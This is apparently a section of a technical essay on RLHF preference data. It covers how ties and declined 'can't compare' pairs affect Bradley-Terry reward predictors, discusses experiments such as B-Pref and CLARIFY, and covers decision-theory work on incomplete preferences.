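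The paper also proposes a correction for datasets without ties, which solves the formula for the learned gap and adjusts the loss accordingly. With θ = 5, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response from 53% to 60%. This gain is a little puzzling because the correction changes the size of a gap but not its direction, so it should not change which response the ideal predictor ranks higher. The gain probably comes from how the adjusted loss affected a short training run, since the uncorrected model was barely better than chance.

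### The shortage of human ties

Only Guo and colleagues' experiment, out of these, had ties chosen by people. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Training | No ties | 17% ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

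Human ties hurt ordinary DPO and helped TODO at the two lower thresholds, as one would hope. A developer's choice, though, is between using the ties with TODO and dropping them with DPO. In that comparison, TODO leads by one point at its best threshold and by 0.4 points at 0.5, the threshold Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments. Their UltraFeedback test set had 1,500 pairs. If the Arena test set was about as large, one point is 15 pairs, or roughly one standard error.

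Simulated ties are a poor substitute for human ones. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* used two language models to judge whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were "equally good". Llama3-70b labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2-72b labelled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the total. In an Arena dataset that Guo and colleagues examined, people labelled 29% of the pairs as ties. The standard for a tie is evidently much stricter when a language model answers yes or no to "equally good" than when a person has a tie button.

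BLEURT and GPT-4 assign a number to every response, so a tie inferred from them only means that two responses have similar scores on a single scale. Human ties can also come from inattention, a lack of expertise or a conflict between two criteria, and these experiments cannot show how a tie model handles such answers. Chen and colleagues say the main remaining test is on human ties. They add that guidelines which force labellers to choose may have made existing preference data fit the Bradley-Terry model better than people's real preferences do.

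### Draws between whole models

The votes behind Arena's ratings are the largest source of human ties. Tang and colleagues found that the tie rate stays nearly constant across rating gaps, which looks like evidence against both tie models, since they predict fewer ties as the gap widens.

But the predicted decline is small at typical rating differences. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to a score gap of 1.15. With the settings used above, Davidson's model predicts draws in 30% of such contests and Rao-Kupper in 25%, compared with 33% between equally rated opponents. A nearly flat draw rate is therefore only weak evidence against either model, and weaker against Davidson's.

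Tang and colleagues found a link between draws and easy questions. This is a bigger problem for ratings, because the chance of a draw then depends on the question as well as on the models. A rating system with a single θ or ν for all questions would count a draw on a trivial question as evidence that the two models are equally good. Similarly, Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of test cricket in which draws did not depend strongly on the teams' strengths.

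For a reward predictor, the true gap between two correct answers is small, so either tie model predicts many ties on easy questions without needing a different θ for them. θ would have to vary if people were more willing to call a tie on some kinds of question than on others, even when the answers differed by the same amount. Arena's votes alone aren't enough to tell whether this happens, because nobody knows the true gap between the answers.

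### Choosing the extra parameter

Adding one number to a model with billions of weights takes almost no extra computation, but the number's value is hard to choose. The researchers in all three projects set it by hand, and under their main settings, equally good responses would tie between 24% and 67% of the time. Chen and colleagues assumed 50% and did not tune it.

Guo and colleagues found that performance changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8, a range in which the implied share of ties between equal responses rises from 5% to 38%. Some runs failed to converge at 0.8, and most failed to at 1.2. The parameter seems to have worked largely as a training setting that controls the margin. If it mainly described how often people call ties, the results should depend more on setting it accurately.

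When the data include ties from human labellers, developers could instead estimate θ or ν along with the scores. One value may not suit everyone, since an expert who notices small differences needs a lower threshold than a novice. A value estimated from a mixed group would predict too many ties for the expert and too few for the novice. Estimating a separate value for each labeller would fix this, but it requires a record of who gave each answer and enough answers from each person.

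The estimate of θ also depends on which answers labellers can choose. If there is no "can't compare" button, some people will press "tie" on pairs they cannot compare, including pairs whose true rewards differ widely. The fitted θ then rises to fit these answers, and the model treats them as evidence that the two responses are nearly equal. Neither Rao and Kupper's model nor Davidson's has a separate outcome for "can't compare", so a developer who collects such answers must still discard them or use a model with a fourth probability.

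## What discarding incomparable pairs does to the estimate

When pairs marked "can't compare" are discarded, the reward predictor trains only on answers from labellers who were willing to choose. It therefore estimates the probability that a labeller prefers the first item, given that the labeller was willing to compare the two. This can differ from the share of labellers who would prefer the first item if everyone had to answer.

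The difference depends on how often each side answers. Suppose a share p of labellers lean towards the first item and the rest lean towards the second. A fraction a₁ of the first group give an answer, and a fraction a₂ of the second group do. The first item's share of the recorded votes is then:

recorded share = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so this becomes:

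learned gap = gap if everyone answered + log(a₁/a₂)

If both groups are equally willing to answer, the last term is zero, and discarding incomparable pairs leaves less data but doesn't bias the gap. If people who lean towards the first item are twice as likely to answer as those who lean towards the second, the learned gap is too high by 0.69. The same formula gives the effect of dropping ties, including the extra 0.31 in the earlier Rao-Kupper example.

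The formula assumes that people who decline to compare a pair still lean one way. Someone who cannot see what happens in a clip, or who has incomplete preferences, may have no leaning. If forced to choose, they may give answers that are closer to guesses than to preferences.

### Pairs that are hard for everyone

All labellers see the same video, so a pendulum off the side of the screen is equally hard for all of them to judge. Whether a labeller declines then depends only on the pair, so a₁ equals a₂ and the answers a pair does get are unbiased. But discarding incomparable pairs still changes which situations the data cover.

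The 2017 data still included some off-screen pendulums, because the instructions let labellers prefer a visible, standing pendulum to one out of view. Labellers following those instructions would mostly have declined to compare an off-screen pendulum with a fallen one. The remaining comparisons would then have given the predictor evidence that a standing pendulum is better than either, but little evidence about which of the two is worse.

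The predictor still had to score both leaving the screen and falling over, even though nobody had compared them. In the robotics tasks, it worked from numbers describing the robot's state rather than from the video, so it could extrapolate from the states people had seen to those they had not. If it happened to score leaving the screen above falling over, a policy that struggled to balance the pendulum could learn to drive off the side. Christiano and colleagues' results show no evident lasting harm, since their policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A policy that has learned to keep the pendulum upright and in view rarely reaches the states that nobody compared.

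Coverage matters more when the predictor is too simple to fit all the pairs. Suppose it scores answers only on length and trains on equal numbers of everyday and programming questions, with the same difference in length in every pair. People prefer the longer answer 80% of the time on everyday questions and 30% of the time on programming questions. If everyone answers, the longer answer gets 55% of the votes, so the predictor learns to give the longer answer a 55% chance of being preferred in every pair.

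Now suppose labellers decline to compare 80% of the programming pairs, regardless of which answer they prefer. The longer answer's share of the recorded votes rises to (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3)/1.2, or 72%. The predictor applies that figure to programming questions too, although only 30% of people prefer the longer answer there.

The usual test would miss this error, because developers normally measure accuracy on held-out votes from the same dataset, which also lack most of the programming pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would agree with 72% of those votes, but with only 55% of people's preferences over all the pairs. A predictor that also took the question into account could learn a different rule for programming, and the only harm from discarding pairs would then be less training data.

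*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) proves a related result about language models. When two responses come from the same source, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the others. But if no set of scores can reproduce every individual preference, the gaps between the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears. The theorem concerns which responses a model generates and does not cover pairs that people decline to compare, though declining also changes how often each comparison appears.

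The effect can be large, as in the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only 27% of people in that example prefer A to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, all three get the same score. If labellers decline half of the comparisons between A and C, the best fit gives A a 61% chance of beating C. If they decline all of them, that chance rises to 88%, because the fit scores A 1 above B and B 1 above C. The error grows even though every answer left in the data is accurate.

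### When some people answer and others decline

Suppose 40 experts and 60 novices compare two answers to a medical question. Thirty-six experts vote for answer A and 4 for B. Of the novices, 70% lean towards B and 30% towards A, but only 12 novices vote. If those 12 split in the same proportion, they add an average of 3.6 votes for A and 8.4 for B. A then has 76% of the recorded votes. If all 60 novices had voted with the same leanings, A would have had 54%.

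The recorded share depends on how many novices answer, even though nobody's opinion changes:

| Novices who answer | Votes for A | Votes for B | Recorded share for A | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 54 | 46 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 30 | 45 | 25 | 64% | 0.59 |
| 12 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 76% | 1.16 |
| 0 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 2.20 |

With 12 novices answering, 73% of people who lean towards A give an answer, but only 27% of those who lean towards B do. The formula adds log(0.73/0.27), or 1.00, to the gap.

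The better figure for a developer depends on what the reward is for. If one answer is medically correct and the other is not, the experts' 90% is the best guide, and the novices' leanings may mostly reflect which answer sounds more reassuring. If the answers differ only in tone, the novices' views matter as much as anyone's, and 54% is the better figure.

The 76% figure is hard to justify for any purpose, because the weight it gives the novices depends on how readily they click "can't tell". Telling them to avoid that button, as the 2017 instructions did, would move the share towards 54%, while telling them to skip any pair they are unsure about would move it towards 90%. Two projects could therefore learn different rewards from the same people comparing the same answers.

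Discarding incomparable pairs can improve a reward if people know the limits of their own knowledge, because it removes the least informed answers. It makes the reward worse if experts are the ones who hesitate. Suppose the medical evidence is complicated, so only 10 of the 40 experts answer, splitting 9 to 1 for A, while all 60 novices answer. A gets 27 of the 70 recorded votes, or 39%, so the predictor ranks B higher. Yet A would have won if everyone had answered, and won easily among the experts. Under the tie models described earlier, dropping ties could widen the gap between two options' rewards but not reverse their order.

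Developers could correct for this if they recorded who declined. In the first example, they could count each of the 12 novices' answers five times to represent all 60 novices, which would bring A's share back to 54%. If they wanted the experts' figure instead, they could use only the experts' answers. The 2017 database did not record declined pairs, so developers could not use it to make the first correction.

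Reweighting also assumes that the novices who answered prefer A at the same rate as those who declined. That may be wrong, since the ones who answered may know more about medicine. The correction is also imprecise with only 12 people. Among all novices, 30% prefer A, but the share in a random group of 12 has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Developers would have to pool many similar pairs to get a reliable correction, especially since most pairs in practice get only one answer.

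### When nobody compares two groups

Labellers may compare items within each of two groups but decline every comparison between the groups. In the earlier example of the draft novel, suppose responses A and B are honest, while C and D are kind. Labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1, and C to D 95% of the time, a reward gap of 2.94. They decline to compare an honest response with a kind one.

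Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D would not change the forecast for any recorded pair, so the answers do not determine the offset between the two groups. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that comparisons determine a unique set of finite scores, apart from one overall constant, only if each group has at least one win over the other however the items are divided into two groups.

The offset between the honest responses and the kind ones matters, unlike the arbitrary offset between prompts, because all four responses answer the same prompt. It determines which responses a policy trained on their scores will favour, but no labeller's answer supports it.

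Training still produces definite scores. Suppose the predictor stores a separate score for each response, and training adds a slight penalty on the squares of the scores. If two scores differ by g and have an average of m, their squares add up to 2m² + g²/2. The penalty is therefore smallest when each group has an average of zero:

| Response | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A (honest) | 0.50 |
| B (honest) | −0.50 |
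| C (kind) | 1.47 |
| D (kind) | −1.47 |

C, the best kind response, leads A, the best honest one, by 0.97, so the predictor gives C about a 72.5% chance of beating A, although nobody has compared them. This lead comes entirely from how badly D, another kind response, did against C. If C had beaten D 99% of the time, the predictor would give C an 86% chance against A. If C had beaten D only 73% of the time, C and A would have equal scores.

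Removing the penalty would not solve the problem. Each answer raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so if all the scores start at zero, each group's average stays at zero.

A single tie between A and C would meet Ford's condition, because a half label counts as half a win for each side. If many answers determine the score gaps within each group and the penalty is slight, that one tie would give A and C nearly the same score. This would help if the labeller found them equally good. But if the labeller pressed "tie" because the two were hard to compare, that one answer would determine how every honest response ranks against every kind one.

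### How a neural network fills the gap

A neural network calculates every score from shared features instead of fitting a separate score for each response, so anything it learns within the two groups also affects comparisons between them.

Suppose the network scores responses on their level of detail. A has 4 units of detail, B has 3, C has 3 and D has 0. If each unit adds 1 to the score, the network predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and that C beats D 95% of the time, which fits the recorded answers as well as the separate scores do. But A's score is also 1 higher than C's, so the network gives A a 73% chance of beating C. The two predictors give the same probabilities for every pair that people compared, but they rank different responses first.

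The network also has to weigh honesty against kindness. If responses in the same group are equally honest and equally kind, those features never differ within a recorded pair, so the answers produce no gradient on their weights. In a simple weighted sum, a penalty on large weights would then push both weights to zero, and the predictor would choose between an honest response and a kind one only by their level of detail.

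Comparisons on other prompts can provide better evidence. If labellers did choose between honest and kind responses about a cover letter, for example, the network could apply the same trade-off to the novel. This is reasonable if people want the same balance in both cases. But if they declined the novel pairs because the right balance was harder to find there, the network would replace their hesitation with a confident answer learned from an easier case.

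These gaps can also affect which pairs labellers see next. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several predictors disagreed, and predictors are likely to disagree where the recorded answers do not constrain them. If labellers decline to compare such a pair, the data doesn't change and the disagreement remains, so the software may keep selecting similar pairs. Because the predictors share the same design, they might also fill the gap in the same way, and their agreement would make an unsupported prediction look reliable.

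### Simulated labellers who skip pairs

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated labellers that have access to the true reward but each depart from perfect answers in a different way. The "skip" labeller declines a pair when neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold. The "equal" labeller calls a tie when the two totals differ by less than a threshold. Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the policy improves.

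The researchers tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. On one of the harder tasks, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the "skip" and "equal" labellers both produced better results than a perfect labeller who always named the clip with the higher reward. Wrong answers hurt performance much more than missing ones. Both algorithms often performed poorly when the labeller chose the worse clip 10% of the time.

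Skipping may have helped because a perfect labeller picks a winner between two failed attempts even when they differ by a tiny amount, and training on that label pushes their scores apart as if the difference mattered. Failed attempts can still be paired with successful ones, so skipping these pairs need not leave any group of clips without comparisons linking it to the rest. Two failed attempts are also closer to a tie, like two fallen pendulums, than to a pair that can't be compared because a pendulum is out of view.

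In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a labeller who skips a pair of clips when their total rewards differ by less than a fraction ε of the average reward for a clip of that length. The paper calls ε the "skip rate", but it is a threshold, not the share of pairs skipped. None of the methods tested used the skipped pairs to train the reward predictor.

The researchers' method, also called CLARIFY, uses skipped pairs to choose better questions. A second network maps each clip to a point in an abstract space, and training moves the clips of a skipped pair closer together and those of a compared pair further apart. The method then favours pairs whose distance suggests the labeller will be able to compare the clips.

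The table compares this method with three others: a plain reward network (MR), a transformer-based reward network (PT), and a method that selects the pairs on which several predictors disagree most (OPRL). The share of pairs answered is an average over four tasks, and the success rate over seven robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Pairs answered, ε = 0.5 | Success, ε = 0.5 | Success, ε = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
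| MR | 43% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| PT | 41% | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| OPRL | 21% | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| CLARIFY | 64% | 57.8% | 54.6% |

Training on the true reward gave an average success rate of 87%. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the labeller skip more readily, lowered the average success rate of all six methods in the paper by 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Results improved on some tasks and worsened on others, and they varied a lot between runs. For several tasks, Mu and colleagues also used better recordings of robot behaviour than an earlier project had, to keep all the methods from failing with a labeller who skips.

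Skipped pairs appear to count towards the fixed budget of questions, so a higher ε leaves fewer answers for training and also changes their coverage. However, on a task in which a robot arm turns a dial, CLARIFY succeeded 59.5% of the time with 100 questions, 77.3% with 500 and 77.8% with 2,000. The main robot-arm tests used 1,000, so losing a few hundred answers should lower its success rate only slightly on that task.

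Labellers answered only about a fifth of OPRL's questions, the lowest share of the four. This fits the concern that choosing pairs by disagreement selects pairs that labellers decline. OPRL still did much better than MR, which had twice as large a share of its questions answered. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on the four-legged robot's walking task. Choosing pairs by the predictors' uncertainty drew more ties from the "equal" labeller than other selection rules did, but led to better behaviour. A few answers on informative pairs can apparently be more useful than many answers on easy ones.

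The CLARIFY paper reports inconsistent results for MR, so the comparison with MR needs some caution. Its main table gives MR success rates of 14.5% and 23.3% on two tasks, but a later table gives 57.3% and 61.0% for what seems to be the same setting. The higher figures match those for OPRL in the main table, so they may be OPRL results mislabelled as MR.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers always selected the pairs most likely to be clear, instead of drawing a more varied sample. Success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on a task in which the arm sweeps an object into a target area. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar. The selection rule caused the lack of variety here, but a dataset could also lack variety if labellers decline every hard pair.

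Adding the training step that uses skipped answers to the rest of the CLARIFY method raised the success rate from 71.3% to 77.5% on the dial task and from 62.2% to 68.0% on the sweeping task. The standard deviations across runs were 3 to 9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Both simulated labellers decline based on the true reward, either because both clips are bad or because they are about equally good. Neither simulation includes labellers who decline because they lack expertise, as a non-programmer might when comparing a working program with a broken one, even though the gap in quality is very wide. The simulated labellers also judge by a single reward, so they never face a conflict between honesty and kindness. The experiments don't mix experts with novices who answer at different rates. They are therefore mostly evidence about discarding near-ties and pairs where both clips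 are bad, which are probably the safest pairs to discard.

### Evidence from human answers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, studied how much hard pairs contribute to a reward model for language. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. For each pair, they subtracted the other response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged this gap across the ten models. They then sorted the pairs by average gap and trained a new model on each tenth of the data.

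| Part of the data, from lowest gap to highest | Accuracy of a model trained only on a tenth from that part |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest 20% | Below chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above chance |

The experiment in the second row doesn't show what ambiguous pairs add when mixed with strict preferences, because it trained a model on ambiguous pairs alone. That model could not rank new responses, but this doesn't by itself justify discarding the pairs. A model trained only on ties cannot rank new responses either, yet ties can still improve a model that also trains on strict preferences.

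The labels on these pairs were also poor. The researchers had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs, and it agreed with people's choices 54% of the time in the group where the average gap was closest to zero. Labellers had to name a winner for every pair, so many of these labels may be close to random. A model trained on them could fail because of the labels even if the responses differed in important ways.

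Dropping the lowest 20% would have discarded useful comparisons whose recorded winners were often wrong. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on those pairs, a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on ordinary pairs. As with the robot arms, the easiest pairs alone made a poor training set. The model trained on the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting.

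These experiments sorted pairs by the models' scores because the labellers had no way to decline. But ten models may give two items equal scores even when anyone could judge the pair, or give widely different scores to two items that people find impossible to compare. Filtering by score therefore does not reproduce the effect of a "can't tell" button.

Mu and colleagues collected real human answers by labelling the pairs themselves. They watched clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk and skipped any pair that was unclear. Each method had three runs, with 100 questions per run.

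| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Reward earned by the final policy | 421 | 266 |

Labellers still answered some hard pairs even though they could skip them. Under OPRL, they disagreed with the true reward on a third of the pairs they answered, although they knew the task well. That leaves about 36 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 55 under CLARIFY. CLARIFY's better policy may have come from clearer questions, more answers or fewer mistakes. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of discarding, because both methods left the skipped pairs out of reward training.

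Christiano and colleagues did not test their discarding rule either. They removed or changed six other parts of their method, such as the use of several predictors, but those tests used answers from a program that never said "can't tell". In the Atari game Q*bert, policies trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, while policies trained on the program's answers eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing. Confused labellers may have answered "can't tell" on many useful pairs, but they may also have given wrong answers, and the results cannot separate the two effects.

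None of these experiments compares a predictor trained without the pairs people marked "can't tell" with one trained on labels for those pairs. To measure the effect directly, researchers could save the declined pairs and give them to labellers with more expertise or more time. They could then train one predictor with the new answers and one without, and test both on other declined pairs. If people declined a pair because the criteria conflicted, more expertise might not produce an answer, and researchers would first have to decide what score would be correct.

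## What the score means for options the labeller would not rank

A labeller may fully understand both items and still decline to choose between them because the criteria conflict. In the earlier example of the draft novel, response A is accurate but cold, and response B is kind but leaves out the draft's worst fault. The reward predictor still scores both responses when the labeller declines to rank them.

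### The completeness axiom

The idea that one number per option can represent a person's preferences comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They considered lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and showed that a person chooses as if maximising the average of a single utility function if their preferences satisfy four axioms:

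- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the probabilities don't abruptly reverse a preference.

A learned reward serves as that utility function. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the belief that all preferences can be quantified among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields.

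Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought it described people inaccurately, as some of the others do, but was also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for intuition. People may also have only rough preferences. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if those chances are swapped, but be unwilling to name the exact break-even point. A labeller could similarly prefer honesty about a fatal flaw in the novel and kindness about a trivial one, without knowing exactly how to trade one off against the other in the cases in between.

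According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, many philosophers and decision theorists agree that rationality doesn't require completeness. Most decision theorists still require a person's preferences to be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps can be filled without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

### A set of utilities that must agree

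Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains of the theory without completeness. If preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

Here E_p(u) is the average utility of lottery p according to the function u. The person prefers p to q if every function in U gives p at least as high an average as q and at least one gives it a higher average. If one function gives p the higher average and another gives q the higher average, the person does not rank the two lotteries. Complete preferences are the special case in which a single function is enough. The theorem assumes that the set of possible outcomes is compact, which is true of any finite list of responses.

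Suppose two functions represent the labeller's preferences about the novel, and A+ is response A with one spelling mistake corrected.

| Response | Utility that stresses honesty | Utility that stresses kindness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (honest but cold) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A+ (A with a spelling mistake corrected) | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| B (kind but incomplete) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so the labeller prefers A+. The functions order A and B differently, and also A+ and B, so the labeller ranks neither pair.

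A reward predictor has to combine the two columns into one score. If it gives honesty a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1 − w, A+ always scores 0.1 more than A. B comes first if w is below 0.475, between A+ and A if w is between 0.475 and 0.5, and last if w is above 0.5. All three orders agree with the labeller's only strict preference, which is for A+ over A.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), a pseudonymous manuscript of the same paper, compares the set U with a single function that respects all of a person's strict preferences and ties. Such a function exists under the theorem's conditions, but nobody can recover the original preferences from it, because it also ranks the pairs that the person left unranked. Maximising it leads to one undominated option, meaning that the person prefers no other available option to it. The set U identifies all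 such options, which in this example are A+ and B.

### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

It is tempting to conclude that a labeller who prefers neither A nor B must find them equally good. The small-improvement argument is the standard reply:

1. The labeller prefers neither A nor B.
2. The labeller prefers A+ to A.
3. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B.
4. The labeller does not prefer A+ to B.
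5. So A and B are not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz turned this into a test in 1986. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) describes the test as counting two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option is, or could be, better than one but not the other.

Philosophers disagree about what passing the test shows. Some think that the two options cannot be compared, some that a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, holds between them, and others that it is vague whether one is better than the other. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". A+ may be neither clearly better than B nor clearly not better, just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

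Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, examine epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If epistemicism is true and these hard cases are vague, then A is better than B, worse than B or exactly as good, and people who call the two incomparable have mistaken their ignorance of the ranking for the absence of one. Flanigan and Halstead do not defend either condition.

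In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Ruth Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness and relies on a separate argument against vagueness. She argues that agreeing on a cut-off for baldness settles a borderline case and leaves nothing to find out, whereas simply declaring A better than B leaves open how the two really compare.

Tie labels are a problem whether or not a complete ranking exists. A+ is better than A, so they cannot both be exactly as good as B, and at least one of the two ties must be wrong. The ties are also not a coherent way to fill gaps in the ranking, because together with the strict preference for A+ over A they violate transitivity.

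Ties are more defensible if the labeller has a single scale but cannot see small differences on it. Suppose the labeller notices only differences greater than 1, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.7 and 1.4. The labeller prefers A+ to A and sees no difference in the other two pairs, so a predictor that scores B between A and A+ is correct.

A second improvement can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a further correction turns A+ into A++, and the labeller prefers A++ to A+. On a single scale with a fixed threshold of 1, A++ must be worth over 2 more than A. B is worth at most 1 more than A, since the labeller saw no difference between them, so the labeller should now prefer A++ to B. If they still decline to rank the two, a single scale with a fixed threshold can't explain their answers. But the threshold might not be fixed, because differences are probably easier to see between two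 versions of the same text than between two unrelated texts.

### Signs of indecision in people's choices

Choices can provide evidence of incomplete preferences even when people have no way to decline. In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened a standard consistency axiom and showed that an observer can then distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by watching what a person chooses. The method relies on third options, because if someone is indifferent between two options, each should compare in the same way with everything else.

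*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies this idea to people who choose differently on different occasions. One of its examples has the same structure as the novel. A person picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. Indifference cannot explain both even splits, because y and z would then be equally good too. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that the person is more likely to be indecisive about x, which corresponds to B here.

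Applying this to a preference dataset would require repeated answers on each pair and a third response close to one of the other two. Most pairs get only one answer, though developers could easily create near-copies like A+. They would also have to allow for labellers' mistakes. The formal definition treats a 99–1 split as a lack of strict preference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid say that someone who chooses this way more plausibly has a strict preference and occasionally slips.

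Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, measured indecision more directly, in online experiments where over 1,300 people compared gambles for money. People could report indifference or skip pairs they could not rank. The researchers discarded skipped pairs, as in the 2017 rule, and estimated each person's preferences from the remaining answers. Unlike the 2017 labellers, participants were then paid according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw.

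In the main sample, 39% of people skipped at least one pair, but they skipped only about 3% of all comparisons. The share who skipped rose to 76% when the researchers made the options more complex and ambiguous. Long responses from a language model are more complex than simple gambles, so labellers might skip more than 3% of comparisons between them.

Lack of information does not seem to have been the main reason people skipped. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Among people who were unsure how likely that was, 43% skipped at least once, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told people the probability, about the same share skipped. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own tastes, in this case how much risk they were willing to take.

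When the same people had to answer without the option to skip or report indifference, their choices broke transitivity far more often. Pairs they had earlier skipped or reported indifference on could explain about a third of these violations. The questions that some people skipped also tended to be the ones on which others reversed an earlier choice. A forced answer on such a pair may therefore poorly predict what the same labeller would choose next time.

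### The three responses in training

Suppose labellers are shown each pair of A, A+ and B equally often. They all prefer A+ to A, and they all answer "can't compare" when B is paired with either.

If developers record both declined pairs as ties, the loss is lowest when B's score is halfway between the other two. Write g for the gap between A+ and A. Each tie then has a gap of g/2, and the total loss for one answer on each pair is:

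loss = −log σ(g) + 2 log(2 cosh(g/4))

Setting the gradient to zero gives:

σ(g) + σ(g/2) = 1.5

The solution is g = 1.51, since σ(1.51) is 0.82 and σ(0.76) is 0.68. The predictor gives A+ an 82% chance of beating A, although every labeller prefers A+. It also gives A+ a 68% chance of beating B, although no labeller would rank A+ against B.

Changing the number of answers on each pair doesn't remove the conflict:

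| Answers on A+ and A for each answer on either other pair | Gap between A+ and A | Chance that A+ beats A | Chance that A+ beats B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 58% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.51 | 82% | 68% |
| 10 | 3.34 | 97% | 84% |

As labellers give more strict answers, the forecast for A+ and A moves closer to what they prefer, but the predictor also assigns a higher probability to A+ beating B. If labellers split evenly on the two hard pairs, forcing them to choose gives the same results as recording ties.

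With more responses, tie labels can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose there are two honest responses, A+ and A, and two kind ones, C and D. Ten labellers compare A+ with A and all prefer A+, while 200 compare C with D and all prefer C. Another 20 decline to compare A+ with D, and 20 decline to compare A with C. Recording these refusals as ties pulls A+'s score down towards D's and A's score up towards C's. With a separate score for each response, the best fit gives A+ a 38% chance of beating A.

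Discarding the declined pairs avoids this reversal. In the three-response case, it leaves only the answers that prefer A+ to A. None of them involves B, so the comparisons are disconnected, as described earlier. A neural network could therefore score B above A+, below A or between them.

Neither method records the refusal. A declined pair stored as a tie looks the same as one whose options labellers found equally good, and a discarded pair looks the same as one nobody saw.

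### What the policy does with the scores

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With ties, A+ scores 0.76 more than B. If β is 0.1, a common choice in DPO, the odds of writing A+ instead of B rise by a factor of about 1,900. If the reference model was equally likely to write either, the optimal policy would write A+ 99.9% of the time.

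The 68% forecast came only from how developers recorded two refusals, but an ideally trained policy would turn it into near certainty. If developers discarded the declined pairs and a neural network happened to score B 0.5 above A+, training would instead multiply the odds of B over A+ by about 150. Either way, the policy would act on a ranking that no labeller gave, and users who ask about their novels would get one response almost every time, either the cold, accurate one or the kind, incomplete one.

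Many of these optimisation methods come from control engineering, where the goal is usually clear, such as using as little energy as possible. Lambert and colleagues point out that most reward functions in that field can define an explicit best behaviour, but models of human preferences cannot. If labellers have no preference between A+ and B, there is no single best response to find.

### Does a refusal call for a different decision?

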